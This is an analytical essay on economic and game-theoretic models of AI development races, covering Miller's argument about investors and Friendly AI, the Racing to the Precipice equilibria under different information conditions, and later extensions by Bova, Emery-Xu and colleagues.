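- The first has a 50 percent chance of riches, a 50 percent chance of failure and no chance of an explosion.
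- The second has a 1 percent chance of riches, a 1 percent chance of failure and a 98 percent chance of an explosion.

If money still has value at the end, the shares beat the bond half the time under either plan. Miller concluded that investors should be equally willing to fund both.

This leaves out a third option, spending the money now. Someone who expects money to be worthless with 98 percent probability has little reason to buy shares or bonds. To be a better choice, on average, than a $1,000 holiday, $1,000 of shares would have to pay more than $2,000 on success under the first plan and more than $100,000 under the second. A risk of extinction can make shares look better than a bond, but not better than a holiday. In the example with two designs, investors would still choose the risky one over spending, because a 6 percent chance of $20,000 is worth $1,200. They would choose it for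 its higher chance of success, and its higher risk of killing them would add nothing to its appeal over spending.

Miller seems to have seen part of this. His popular book *Singularity Rising* came out in October 2012, and Hanson reviewed an advance copy in *Miller’s Singularity Rising*. According to Hanson, Miller argued that development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought that non-investors would gain or lose as much as they would.

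### Why a company might avoid Friendly AI

The oddest result in Miller's chapter is that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with Friendly AI. Suppose someone has published a method for building an AI that would almost certainly use its power to create a utopia. A company has a 2 percent chance of building a general AI. If it succeeds, it can either let the AI improve itself without limit or keep it under control and sell its services.

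Investors get paid only if the company keeps the AI under control, so they want a promise that it will. If the company uses the friendly method, they have no reason to believe the promise, because once the AI existed, everybody would prefer the utopia, including the company's managers and the investors themselves. The investors would be delighted to live in it, but they would have done so anyway, without paying for the company's computers.

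If the company uses a design whose explosion would kill everyone, the promise is easy to believe, because no sane manager would break it. A company that needs money therefore has a reason to choose a design that makes the friendly method hard to use. But an explosion can also happen by accident, and with this design it is much more likely to be fatal.

Miller allowed an exception in a footnote. A company might adopt the friendly method if the method made failure less likely but didn't guarantee that an explosion would turn out well. The company would then have a commercial reason to use the method and a selfish reason not to set off an explosion on purpose.

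The argument also depends on old property rights not carrying over into the utopia. If the company could build a friendly AI that paid its shareholders before doing anything else, it could promise them both a profit and the utopia. This would be unfair to everyone who couldn't afford shares, but it would remove the company's reason to avoid the friendly method. Miller rules out this arrangement by assuming that an explosion wipes out all past investments.

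### Would investors really be so indifferent?

Miller expected some readers to object that a utopia might offer billions of years of happiness, so even a tiny chance of bringing one about should matter to an investor. He replied that people who discount the future in the usual way may see little difference between fifty years of bliss and an eternity of it. He also pointed out that many people who already believed in an intelligence explosion thought donations to the Singularity Institute made a good outcome more likely, yet most of them, including Miller, still spent money on holidays, sweets and video games.

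This is good evidence that people often ignore small effects on large risks, but weaker evidence about what they would do if a company openly offered to raise the risk in exchange for a profit. Many people who never give to charity would still refuse to invest in something they thought might kill their children. Miller excluded such moral motives by assuming that investors are self-interested, as he thought almost all of them are.

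Muehlhauser asked Miller why investors would fund something that had a decent chance of destroying everything, when they could refuse and urge others to refuse too. Miller compared it to a mine from Tolkien that probably contains a very valuable metal, but where digging might wake a monster that would destroy civilisation. The miner tells each investor that plenty of other people don't believe in the monster and will put up the money, and that somebody else will dig eventually if he doesn't. He argues that investors may as well have a share of the metal, since they face the danger whether or not they invest.

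The last part of the miner's pitch depends on rival mines, but the rest would hold even if there were only one mine. Miller said a selfish investor cares about how much their own investment changes the chance of destruction, and for most investors that change is close to zero.

Bayesian Investor's *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a review on an investment blog, raises a more practical doubt, that small investors would probably not know enough about an AI project to influence it. The company might keep the project quiet or describe it dishonestly, and even an accurate report would sound much like earlier reports about projects that failed. Investors who can't tell a dangerous design from a safe one will fund whichever seems more likely to make money, so they will neither favor a design for its danger, as Miller feared, nor avoid it.

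In a comment that Springer printed directly after Miller's chapter, Hanson doubted that the company would have many small shareholders. He thought an ambitious and risky AI project was more likely to come from a private company, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Private companies made 54.5 percent of American business investment in 2007, not counting housing. A controlling shareholder manages 83.2 percent of them, and such a shareholder can affect what the company does and would probably consider outcomes in which money loses its value. Hanson suggested that if small shareholders' neglect of these outcomes is a problem, it might be better for private companies to do the most ambitious AI research.

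A controlling owner would help, but not enough. In the example with two designs, suppose one person puts up the whole $1 billion and would receive $20 billion if the company succeeded. The risky design earns $1.2 billion on average, $200 million more than the bond, but carries a one-in-five chance of death. An owner who values their own life at $10 billion would turn this down. But the same owner would accept the design if the chance of extinction were just under 2 percent, about 80 times the limit that suits society, because they count only their own death rather than all eight billion.

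### Hanson's main objection and Miller's reply

Hanson agreed that Miller's conclusions followed from his assumptions, but he thought the assumptions were extreme and very unlikely. Miller had imagined one company that develops a whole AI system in one go and succeeds so quickly that the world changes overnight. Hanson later told Muehlhauser that he instead expected an AI industry in which each company competes with several others to make a small part of the product, and no single innovation adds very much.

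Miller had explained the case for doubt fairly well in his book. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Miller compares a self-improving AI to a James Bond villain who invents superweapons on a private island. A few henchmen could never outdo all the world's weapons developers, and similarly, an AI only slightly cleverer than von Neumann would have no chance of out-inventing all of humanity in a few days.

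In his reply to Hanson, Miller conceded that his analysis becomes worthless if an intelligence explosion is unlikely enough. He accepted that an explosion would be a sharp break with the history of technology, which supports Hanson. But largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments, he saw a significant chance that an AI could go from human level to something vastly smarter within days. Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky would probably reply that history offers several comparisons, and that some of them, such as the evolution of the human brain, point to a rapid explosion. Muehlhauser himself preferred to treat each comparison as a separate model and combine them into one estimate.

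Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in 2008, and Miller's chapter can't settle it. But part of his argument would still hold if the disaster were slower and less complete. If an AI accident killed a million people but left the courts and markets working, the victims' families could sue. The company's shares might become worthless while government bonds kept their value, so investors would have a reason to care about the risk. They would still accept more danger than society should, because they couldn't lose more than they had invested, however much damage the company did. Miller's stranger result, that danger makes the shares more attractive, holds only if the disaster ruins bondholders too.

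### What could change the incentives

Hanson credited Miller with the argument that preventing the destruction of the world can be a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods. A company that spends $1 billion on safety tests bears the whole cost, but nearly all the benefit goes to people who never bought its shares or products.

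Governments often deal with externalities through taxes or rules, but Miller doubted that this would work for AI. Restricting AI research would be a heavy economic and military burden for an advanced country, and no institution can enforce rules on the whole world. Governments had already failed to reach a binding agreement to limit greenhouse gases. He thought that even if they all wanted to restrict AI, they almost certainly couldn't stop small groups of programmers from working in secret.

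Miller had more hope for charities such as the Singularity Institute. Ideally the institute would create a utopia itself, but if it couldn't, its research might still make safe designs cheaper for companies. In the example with two designs, free research that cut the cost of the careful design by more than a fifth would make that design a better investment than the bond. The research would have to cut the cost by almost half for investors to prefer the careful design to the risky one.

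## Racing to the Precipice: the model and its three equilibria

James Miller expected rivals to push an AI company to take more risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues tried to calculate how much risk a race would produce. They reduced the race to a few numbers, let each team choose how careful to be, and looked for the Nash equilibrium.

The model grew out of the two-sentence sketch in the 2011 abstract by Shulman and Armstrong. It keeps two of the sketch's inputs, the number of competitors and the wish to win, and combines the other two, random noise in development times and the exchange rate between risk and speed, into a single number. It also covers what the teams know about their own and each other's ability, which the sketch did not.

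Armstrong and colleagues published the report on 1 October 2013, according to the University of Oxford's archive. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced it on 27 November and reproduced the abstract. The 2016 journal version is six pages long.

### Teams, scores and payoffs

The model uses five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, whatever the others have.
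- **μ** is the highest capability a team can have.
- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works and makes a profit with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. A team that finishes first counts as the winner even if its AI causes a disaster.

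Since s runs from 0 to 1 and is subtracted from the score, one unit of capability is the head start a team gives up by taking full precautions. Suppose full precautions delay a project by six months, and the most capable possible team would otherwise finish a year before the least capable. Then μ is 2. If full precautions delay a project by two years instead, μ is 0.5, and a weak team that skips them can easily beat a strong team that doesn't. μ can therefore replace both the noise and the exchange rate in the 2011 sketch. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, similarly read μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

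Every team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with no enmity values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success. The disaster could be human extinction, but Bova and colleagues point out that the payoffs also fit a smaller accident that deprives every team of the whole prize, for example by leading to a complete ban on the technology.

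Here is an invented race between three teams, with μ = 1.2 and e = 0.5. The safety levels are arbitrary for now.

| Team | Capability | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B wins even though A is more capable, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Expected utility is 0.4 for B and 0.2 each for A and C.

A would do better to cut its safety to 0.5. Its score would rise to 0.6, and it would win with an expected payoff of 0.5. The world would also be a little safer, because A would replace a team that took even fewer precautions. But B can respond by cutting its own safety to 0.29, which raises its score to 0.61. Its expected payoff is then 0.29, compared with 0.25 if it lets A win. These safety levels are therefore not an equilibrium, and how far the teams cut safety depends on what they know.

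### When nobody knows any team's capability

Armstrong and colleagues began with teams that don't even know their own capability, which they thought was close to the state of AI research at the time. An organisation knew how much money and talent it had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so it could not tell how far its resources would take it.

All the teams are then in the same position, and in the equilibrium Armstrong and colleagues looked for, they all choose the same safety level, s. Each wins with probability 1/n.

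Now let one team cut its safety by a very small amount, ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its best rival by less than ε. The team's capability could be anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance that it falls in that narrow strip is ε/μ. When it does, the team gets s from its own AI instead of (1 − e)s from the rival's, a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

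ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is

ε × 1/n.

If the gain is larger than the loss, every team wants to cut further, and if it is smaller, every team wants to be more careful. At the equilibrium they are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so **s = μ/(en)**.

Safety can't go above 1, so if μ is as large as en or larger, all the teams take full precautions.

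In the example, en is 1.5 and s is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. To check this, suppose a team cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.2, or 0.0083, and each such win is worth an extra 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it gains 0.0033. It also loses 0.01/3, or 0.0033, so the gain and loss cancel. If all the teams had started at full safety, the gain would have been 0.0042, which is more than the loss.

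### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can base its safety level on it. An equilibrium is then a rule, s(x), that gives the safety level for every capability a team might have. Each team's choice must be the best on average over the capabilities its rivals might have. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a more capable team always has a higher score, even after its precautions lower that score. They reasoned that a team would discard any extra ability that made it less likely to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later proved that the assumption holds at every equilibrium of a similar race between two states.

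The most capable team therefore wins. A team with capability x beats any one rival with probability x/μ, and beats all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

Armstrong and colleagues solved for s(x) with calculus, but there is a shortcut. Suppose the rule is a straight line, s = ax, and look for the value of a that makes it an equilibrium. A team's score is then x − ax, or (1 − a)x. If the team cuts its safety by ε, its score rises by ε, and it can now beat rivals with capabilities up to x + ε/(1 − a). Its chance of winning becomes

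[(x + ε/(1 − a))/μ]^(n−1).

Multiplying out the bracket and dropping everything that contains ε² or a higher power, the increase in its chance of winning is

ε × (n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − a)μ^(n−1)].

The rivals that the team has just overtaken have almost the same capability as it does, so they have chosen almost the same safety level, ax. Beating one of them is worth e × ax. The cost of the cut is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the gain equal to the cost, ε, μ and x all cancel:

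ea(n − 1)/(1 − a) = 1

ea(n − 1) = 1 − a

a = 1/(en − e + 1).

So **s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**, again capped at 1. This line satisfies the assumption about scores because (1 − a)x increases with x. Other curves also solve Armstrong and colleagues' equation, but as capability approaches zero they rise to infinity or fall below zero, which a safety level can't do.

In the example, en − e + 1 is 2, so each team's safety level is half its capability. A chooses 0.55, B chooses 0.45 and C chooses 0.2. A wins, with a 45 percent chance of disaster.

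Weak teams skimp on safety because they have little to lose. C expects to win only one race in nine, so its precautions protect nobody in the other eight. If C cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 11.1 to about 12.3 percent, a relative increase of about 10 percent. The same cut raises A's chance from 84 to 87 percent, a relative increase of less than 4 percent. A would also add danger to a win that was already likely.

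A team with a capability of en − e + 1 or more takes full precautions. In the example this threshold is 2 and the maximum capability, μ, is only 1.2, so every team skips some precautions. If μ were 3, teams with capabilities between 2 and 3 would take full precautions, and only weaker teams would take risks. The rule does not include μ, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses the same safety level whether μ is 1.2 or 3. This is because a higher μ reduces the gain and the loss from cutting safety in the same proportion.

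### When every team knows every capability

When all information is public, each team knows exactly how far it is ahead or behind. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best. If the best team chooses safety level s, the second-best can beat it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by taking more risk.

The second team then compares two results. If it just manages to overtake, it can expect almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It doesn't care which of these happens when

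s − Δ = (1 − e)s

es = Δ

**s = Δ/e**.

This is the highest safety level at which the second team would not gain by overtaking the leader. If the leader were less careful, it would still win, but it would risk its prize for no benefit. When Δ is at least e, the leader can take full precautions and no team will challenge it.

In the example, A leads B by 0.2, so A's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. B could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth slightly more, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win at just under 0.4 and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get from letting A win.

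Team C doesn't affect the result. It is 0.7 behind A, so even with no precautions it couldn't overtake a leader whose safety level is 0.4. A third team closer to the front wouldn't change the result either, because it would have to take more risk than the second team to win, and the second team already finds the risk not worth taking.

Armstrong and colleagues gave only the leader's safety level, since the second team's has no effect on the danger. But the second team's choice still matters to the equilibrium, because the leader, A, would take more precautions if the second team, B, took full precautions. B has to choose a level that gives A no reason to change its own, which is s − Δ, or 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the same answer in general form, with the second team's safety equal to (1 − e) times the leader's.

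### The average chance of disaster

The 45 and 60 percent chances are for one set of teams. To get an overall figure, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have had. No averaging is needed when nobody knows any team's capability, because every team then chooses the same safety level s and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The other averages need integration, but most of the answer follows from the fact that n numbers drawn at random between 0 and μ divide the range into n + 1 parts that are equal on average. The best team's capability therefore averages nμ/(n + 1), and its lead over the second averages μ/(n + 1). With three teams and μ = 1.2, these averages are 0.9 and 0.3. Substituting the general expressions into the rules for s(x) and Δ/e gives the formulas for low μ.

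| What teams know | Chance of disaster, low μ | Chance of disaster, high μ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0, if μ ≥ en |
| Own capability only | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n], if μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Every capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n], if μ ≥ e |

The formulas for high μ account for the fact that safety cannot exceed 1. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is possible only if all n teams have capabilities below en − e + 1, which happens with probability [(en − e + 1)/μ]^n. In that case, the highest capability averages n/(n + 1) of that limit, so the leading team's safety averages n/(n + 1) and the risk averages 1/(n + 1). Multiplying this average risk by the probability gives the formula in the table.

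When every capability is public, a lead of e makes the leader completely safe, so a larger lead does not reduce the risk further. The lead exceeds e with probability [(μ − e)/μ]^n, and the average excess is then (μ − e)/(n + 1). The formula for low μ treats this excess as if it reduced the risk, so the formula for high μ adds back the probability times the average excess, divided by e. In the example, this correction raises the risk by about 7 percentage points.

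With n = 3, μ = 1.2 and e = 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 20 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 55 percent when each team knows only its own, and 47 percent when all teams' capabilities are public.

This risk lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. Before anyone's capability is known, each team has an equal chance of winning, and Bova and colleagues use this to calculate a team's expected payoff as the average safety multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. In the example the multiplier is two-thirds, so a team could expect 0.67 if every team took full precautions. It can expect 0.53 when no team knows any capability, including its own, and only 0.30 when each team knows its own. Every team would agree to take full precautions if it could trust the others to do so.

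### Small changes, ties and narrow wins

Where teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, the derivations are correct only to first order, keeping terms in ε and dropping terms in ε² and above. Armstrong and colleagues labelled the dropped terms O(ε), which would normally mean these could be as large as the terms kept. This looks like a notational slip and doesn't affect the answers.

Dropping these terms is harmless for a very small cut in safety, but it doesn't show whether a team could gain from a large one. In the example where nobody knows any capability, a team couldn't gain from a large cut. Its expected payoff is 0.533 if it keeps its safety at 0.8. If it cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 42 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 0.525. If it raises its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning falls to 26 percent and its expected payoff to 0.528.

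The public case doesn't use ε, since the second team compares two whole outcomes. Its problem is that the race ends in a tie. With safety levels of 0.4 and 0.2, A and B both score 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the top team always wins, but gave no rule for ties. A could guarantee a win by cutting its safety to 0.399, but 0.3999 would also work, and there is no smallest cut. Emery-Xu and colleagues provide a better reason to accept the result. They studied a race with some luck in it, where ties don't cause this problem, and found that the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e as the luck shrinks to zero.

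The model leaves out luck, so the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. If A cuts its safety to 0.399, it beats B by 0.701 to 0.7 and is certain to get the AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it means that the teams understand the research process perfectly.

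## Racing to the Precipice: what raises and lowers the danger

With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the race is completely safe if neither team knows either team's capability, and ends in disaster about 40% of the time if both teams know both capabilities. The table applies the formulas to this race and five others. Information is "private" when each team knows only its own capability, and "public" when every team knows every capability.

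| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

Armstrong published a post about the paper, *AI arms race*, on LessWrong in May 2017. A reader pointed out in the comments that only races with an enmity of 1 are strictly winner-take-all. The reader also thought that nothing in the model was specific to AI and that it would fit a race for bioengineering or a superweapon equally well. Armstrong and colleagues had written in 2013 that the model could apply to other technology races where the first to finish gains a large advantage.

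### Ability, enmity and the number of teams

When μ is high, the teams' abilities are spread widely, so a small gain in speed overtakes fewer rivals. If two teams have no information and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 18 percentage points when μ is 0.5, but only by about 5 when μ is 2. With private information, a higher μ makes an able, and therefore careful, team more likely to win. With public information, a higher μ increases the leader's average lead.

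In the extreme case where μ is zero, all the teams are equally able. Any team can then win by being slightly less careful than the others, so the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group post on Bostrom's description of the race, notes that a winner benefits from its own precautions, so racers would often prefer a smaller chance of a prize worth having. In many models they end up with some safety, but too little.

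Lower enmity (e) reduces the danger because a team gains less by overtaking a rival. With two teams, μ = 2 and public information, the chance that the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions rises from 25 percent when e is 1 to 56 percent when e is 0.5.

A team doesn't have to like its rivals to have low enmity. Bova and colleagues examined a pledge by every company to give a share τ of the winner's profits to good causes. Let d be how much the companies dislike this use of the money, from 0 (as good as their own success) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The pledge reduces enmity from e to

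e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If two companies with μ = 2 each pledge half their profits, and d is 0.5, their enmity e falls from 1 to 0.67. With public information, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 30 percent. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.35, even though the winner gives away half its profits. But Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any court case about the pledge.

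More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With no information, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI than one of two teams would. With public information, the leader's average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams are added. When μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

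Adding teams can reduce the danger only when information is private and μ is high. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues explained that only weak teams take risks when information is private, and that a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The paper's explanation works for very high values of μ but is incomplete at μ = 4, because extra rivals also make each team less careful. A team needs a capability of 1.5 to take full precautions when there are two teams, and 3 when there are five. The chance that every team falls short of this level rises from 14 to 24 percent. Five teams are still safer because, when all of them fall short, the most capable one usually does so only slightly, which lowers the average risk in those races from one in three to one in six.

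This exception has little practical use. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8. If full precautions delay a project by six months, this means the best possible team would have to be about 23 months ahead of the worst. If the teams then learned each other's capabilities, five teams would be more than twice as dangerous as two. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations and require a way to ensure the new teams didn't recall each other's capabilities.

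Another reader of *AI arms race* imagined a thousand teams, several of which would succeed at about the same time and divide the world between different AIs. The model excludes this outcome because it counts only the first AI. But if full precautions take six months and μ is 2, the first of a thousand equally careful teams would finish, on average, less than nine hours ahead of the second. It is hard to believe that the first team could secure the whole prize in that time.

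### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that information increases the danger, and described this as a special case of an information hazard. In their model, a race in which teams have no information is always at least as safe as one in which they have private or public information.

In the model, private information is never safer than no information. With no information, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en). With private information, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses only μ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher, and weaker teams choose lower levels. When a weak team takes risks because it has little to lose, a slightly stronger team has to take more risks to stay ahead of it, and so on up to the strongest team.

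With public information, the teams may learn that one of them is far ahead, which makes the race safe, or that they are nearly level, which makes it very dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions in a quarter of races. In the rest, the chance of disaster averages 56 percent. If the teams had known nothing, they would have taken full precautions in those races too.

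The zero in the no-information column is exact within the model, although a reader of *A model of AI development*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion of the report, suspected it was an approximation. If one of these two teams cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.494, and larger cuts lower the payoff further. The zero does depend on the doubtful assumption that full precautions remove all risk.

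The same reader hoped to bring the risk close to zero by registering all AI research and making researchers communicate only through an authority. But researchers who can't talk to their rivals still learn how well their own work is going. That is private information, and with it the chance of disaster in this race is 33 percent.

Public information is safer than private when μ and e are both low. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private. This exception is fairly broad. At e = 0.5, two teams are safer with public information until μ reaches about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that private information is safer at e = 1, but their formulas give the same risk for both whenever μ is 1 or less.

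Private information can make even friendly teams dangerous. Suppose two teams have μ = 0.5 and hardly mind losing, with e = 0.01. If information is public, a lead of only 0.01 lets the leader take full precautions. The chance of disaster is then 2 percent, compared with 67 percent if information is private.

In the private case, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.396, for a score of 0.004. All the other possible scores are almost as close to zero. If the team raised its safety by just 0.002, it would lose to any rival with a capability above about 0.2, and the weakest of those rivals would have a safety level of only about 0.2. A well-meaning team therefore takes risks because it might otherwise lose to a weaker and more careless team.

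Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public information is less risky than private unless small leads decide the race.

Knowing its own capability could also make a team safer in a way the model leaves out. A reader of *AI arms race* pointed out that a laboratory may invest much more in safety once its leaders believe their current or near-term work could threaten humanity's existence. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team understands the danger from the start and knows exactly how much safety its precautions provide. If real teams underestimate the danger at first, learning that they are close to success could make them more careful. This is a good reason to doubt the result about a team's knowledge of its own capability, but it has less bearing on what teams know about their rivals.

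### Secrecy can cost more than it saves

Armstrong and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that even if knowledge makes a race more dangerous, secrecy can make trust harder to build, and so make agreements harder to reach. EA Forum's *AI race* treats this as a second information hazard, because teams that hear ignorance is safer may adopt a culture of secrecy.

With two teams, enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 2, keeping capabilities private instead of public lowers the chance of disaster from 22.9 to 18.8 percent. The model keeps enmity fixed, but if secrecy reduced trust between the teams, even a small loss could cancel this benefit. The chance of disaster would return to about 22.9 percent if enmity rose to 0.66, and would reach 33 percent if it rose to 1.

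One reader in the 2013 discussion was pleased to have a paper to cite when people complained that MIRI was too secretive. The paper only weakly supports MIRI's secrecy, because MIRI mainly worried that its research could help others build a dangerous AI, while the model deals with information about each team's capability. A secretive team also still knows its own capability, so secrecy makes that information private, which can be more dangerous than making it public.

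Sharing methods has a different effect from revealing capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capability, could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives. A project might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more clearly beneficial.

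With public information, the chance of disaster depends only on the number of teams and the ratio of μ, the spread of their abilities, to e, their enmity. If sharing between two teams halves both μ and e, the danger doesn't change. Sharing safety techniques is more promising, since it could build trust without helping a weaker team catch up.

### What Armstrong and colleagues advised

Armstrong and colleagues made five suggestions:

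- Encourage teams to merge.
- Reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, starting joint projects or agreeing on common aims.
- Direct research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.
- Encourage teams to share information about their capabilities when μ and e are low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher.
- Consider agreements to take more precautions than the equilibrium level, especially when the race is very dangerous.

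The model supports the aims of the first three, apart from the exception for extra teams under private information. It does not show that anyone can achieve those aims, or that improving one number leaves the others unchanged.

The effect of a merger, for example, depends on who merges. In the earlier race between A (capability 1.1), B (0.9) and C (0.4), with an enmity of 0.5 and public information, A's lead of 0.2 left a 60 percent chance of disaster. If A and B merge and their joint capability is still 1.1, they are 0.7 ahead of C and can take full precautions. If B and C merge instead and reach a capability of 1.0, A's lead falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The formulas don't reflect this difference because every team's capability in them is a random draw from the same range, even if the team was formed by mergers.

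A reader of *AI arms race* concluded from its advice that people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to hire most AI researchers and buy the smaller groups, but doubted that a non-profit could afford this. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, but James Miller had argued a year before the report that investors might push even a lone company into a risky design. A monopoly would also leave one organisation in control of the AI.

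The advice on enmity came with the slogan "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," which overstates the benefit of reducing enmity when information is private and μ is low. With two teams and μ = 0.5, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of disaster only from 83 to 67 percent. Trust would help much more if the teams also used it to show each other how capable they were, or to reach an agreement.

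Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, because it depends mostly on the technology, and they didn't name any research approach that would raise it. Some readers thought precautions might slow development less than the model assumes. In the 2013 discussion, one complained that the model left out reputation. Cars, for example, have airbags partly because customers want safety. The same reader said that people who choose which factors to include can get whatever result they want. Another replied that organisations can protect their reputations dishonestly, as the Soviet Union did when it kept Chernobyl out of its domestic news for three days.

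Miles Brundage similarly suggested in *Superintelligence 28* that customers might reward careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people for a long time may need to be safe to be useful. Someone in the discussion replied that such incentives would be welcome, but that people should concentrate on cases where incentives work against safety.

The model can represent part of Brundage's argument. Halving the amount that precautions slow a team down has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams, e = 0.5 and public information, raising μ from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of disaster from 23 to 12 percent. If precautions don't slow a team down at all, the team has no reason to skip them.

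The suggestion about agreements goes beyond the model, in which teams choose their precautions separately and nobody can make a binding promise. Still, the results suggest that an agreement would be easier to reach early, because every team has the same interest in full precautions before anyone knows who is ahead. Later, the leader may see no need for an agreement, and a team that is behind may not want to give up its best chance of catching up. *Superintelligence 28* gives a similar reason for starting to collaborate early, but adds that this is difficult while few people think the project is important.

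## Later race models that change the assumptions

In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, precautions only slow a team down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The teams all mind losing equally and develop their abilities independently, and an AI that comes second is worth nothing. Later researchers have changed each of these assumptions, and some of the 2013 results have held up much better than others.

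### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the model for a race between two states, but added luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the race becomes more like the one in the 2013 model. At m = 6, a state wins 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95 percent of the time with a lead of 0.5. If full precautions delay a project by six months, those leads are about 18 days and three months.

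Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners. It also changes what the 2013 model implied about information. States that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own. But public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide the race. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

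Luck makes a small cut in safety much less useful to states that can see they are nearly level, so they quickly become more careful. When information is private, weak states cause most of the danger, and luck hardly changes their choices.

The switch at 6 is not a general rule. With these values of μ and enmity and no luck at all, the 2013 formulas give a 49.5 percent chance of disaster whether information is public or private. At higher values of μ, public information is clearly worse. The chance that two states are nearly level falls in proportion to μ, while the chance that both are weak falls with its square. For two teams without luck, and μ of at least e + 1, the 2013 formulas make public information riskier when

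μ > [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first bracket cubed, which seems to be a slip, since it conflicts with their own example.

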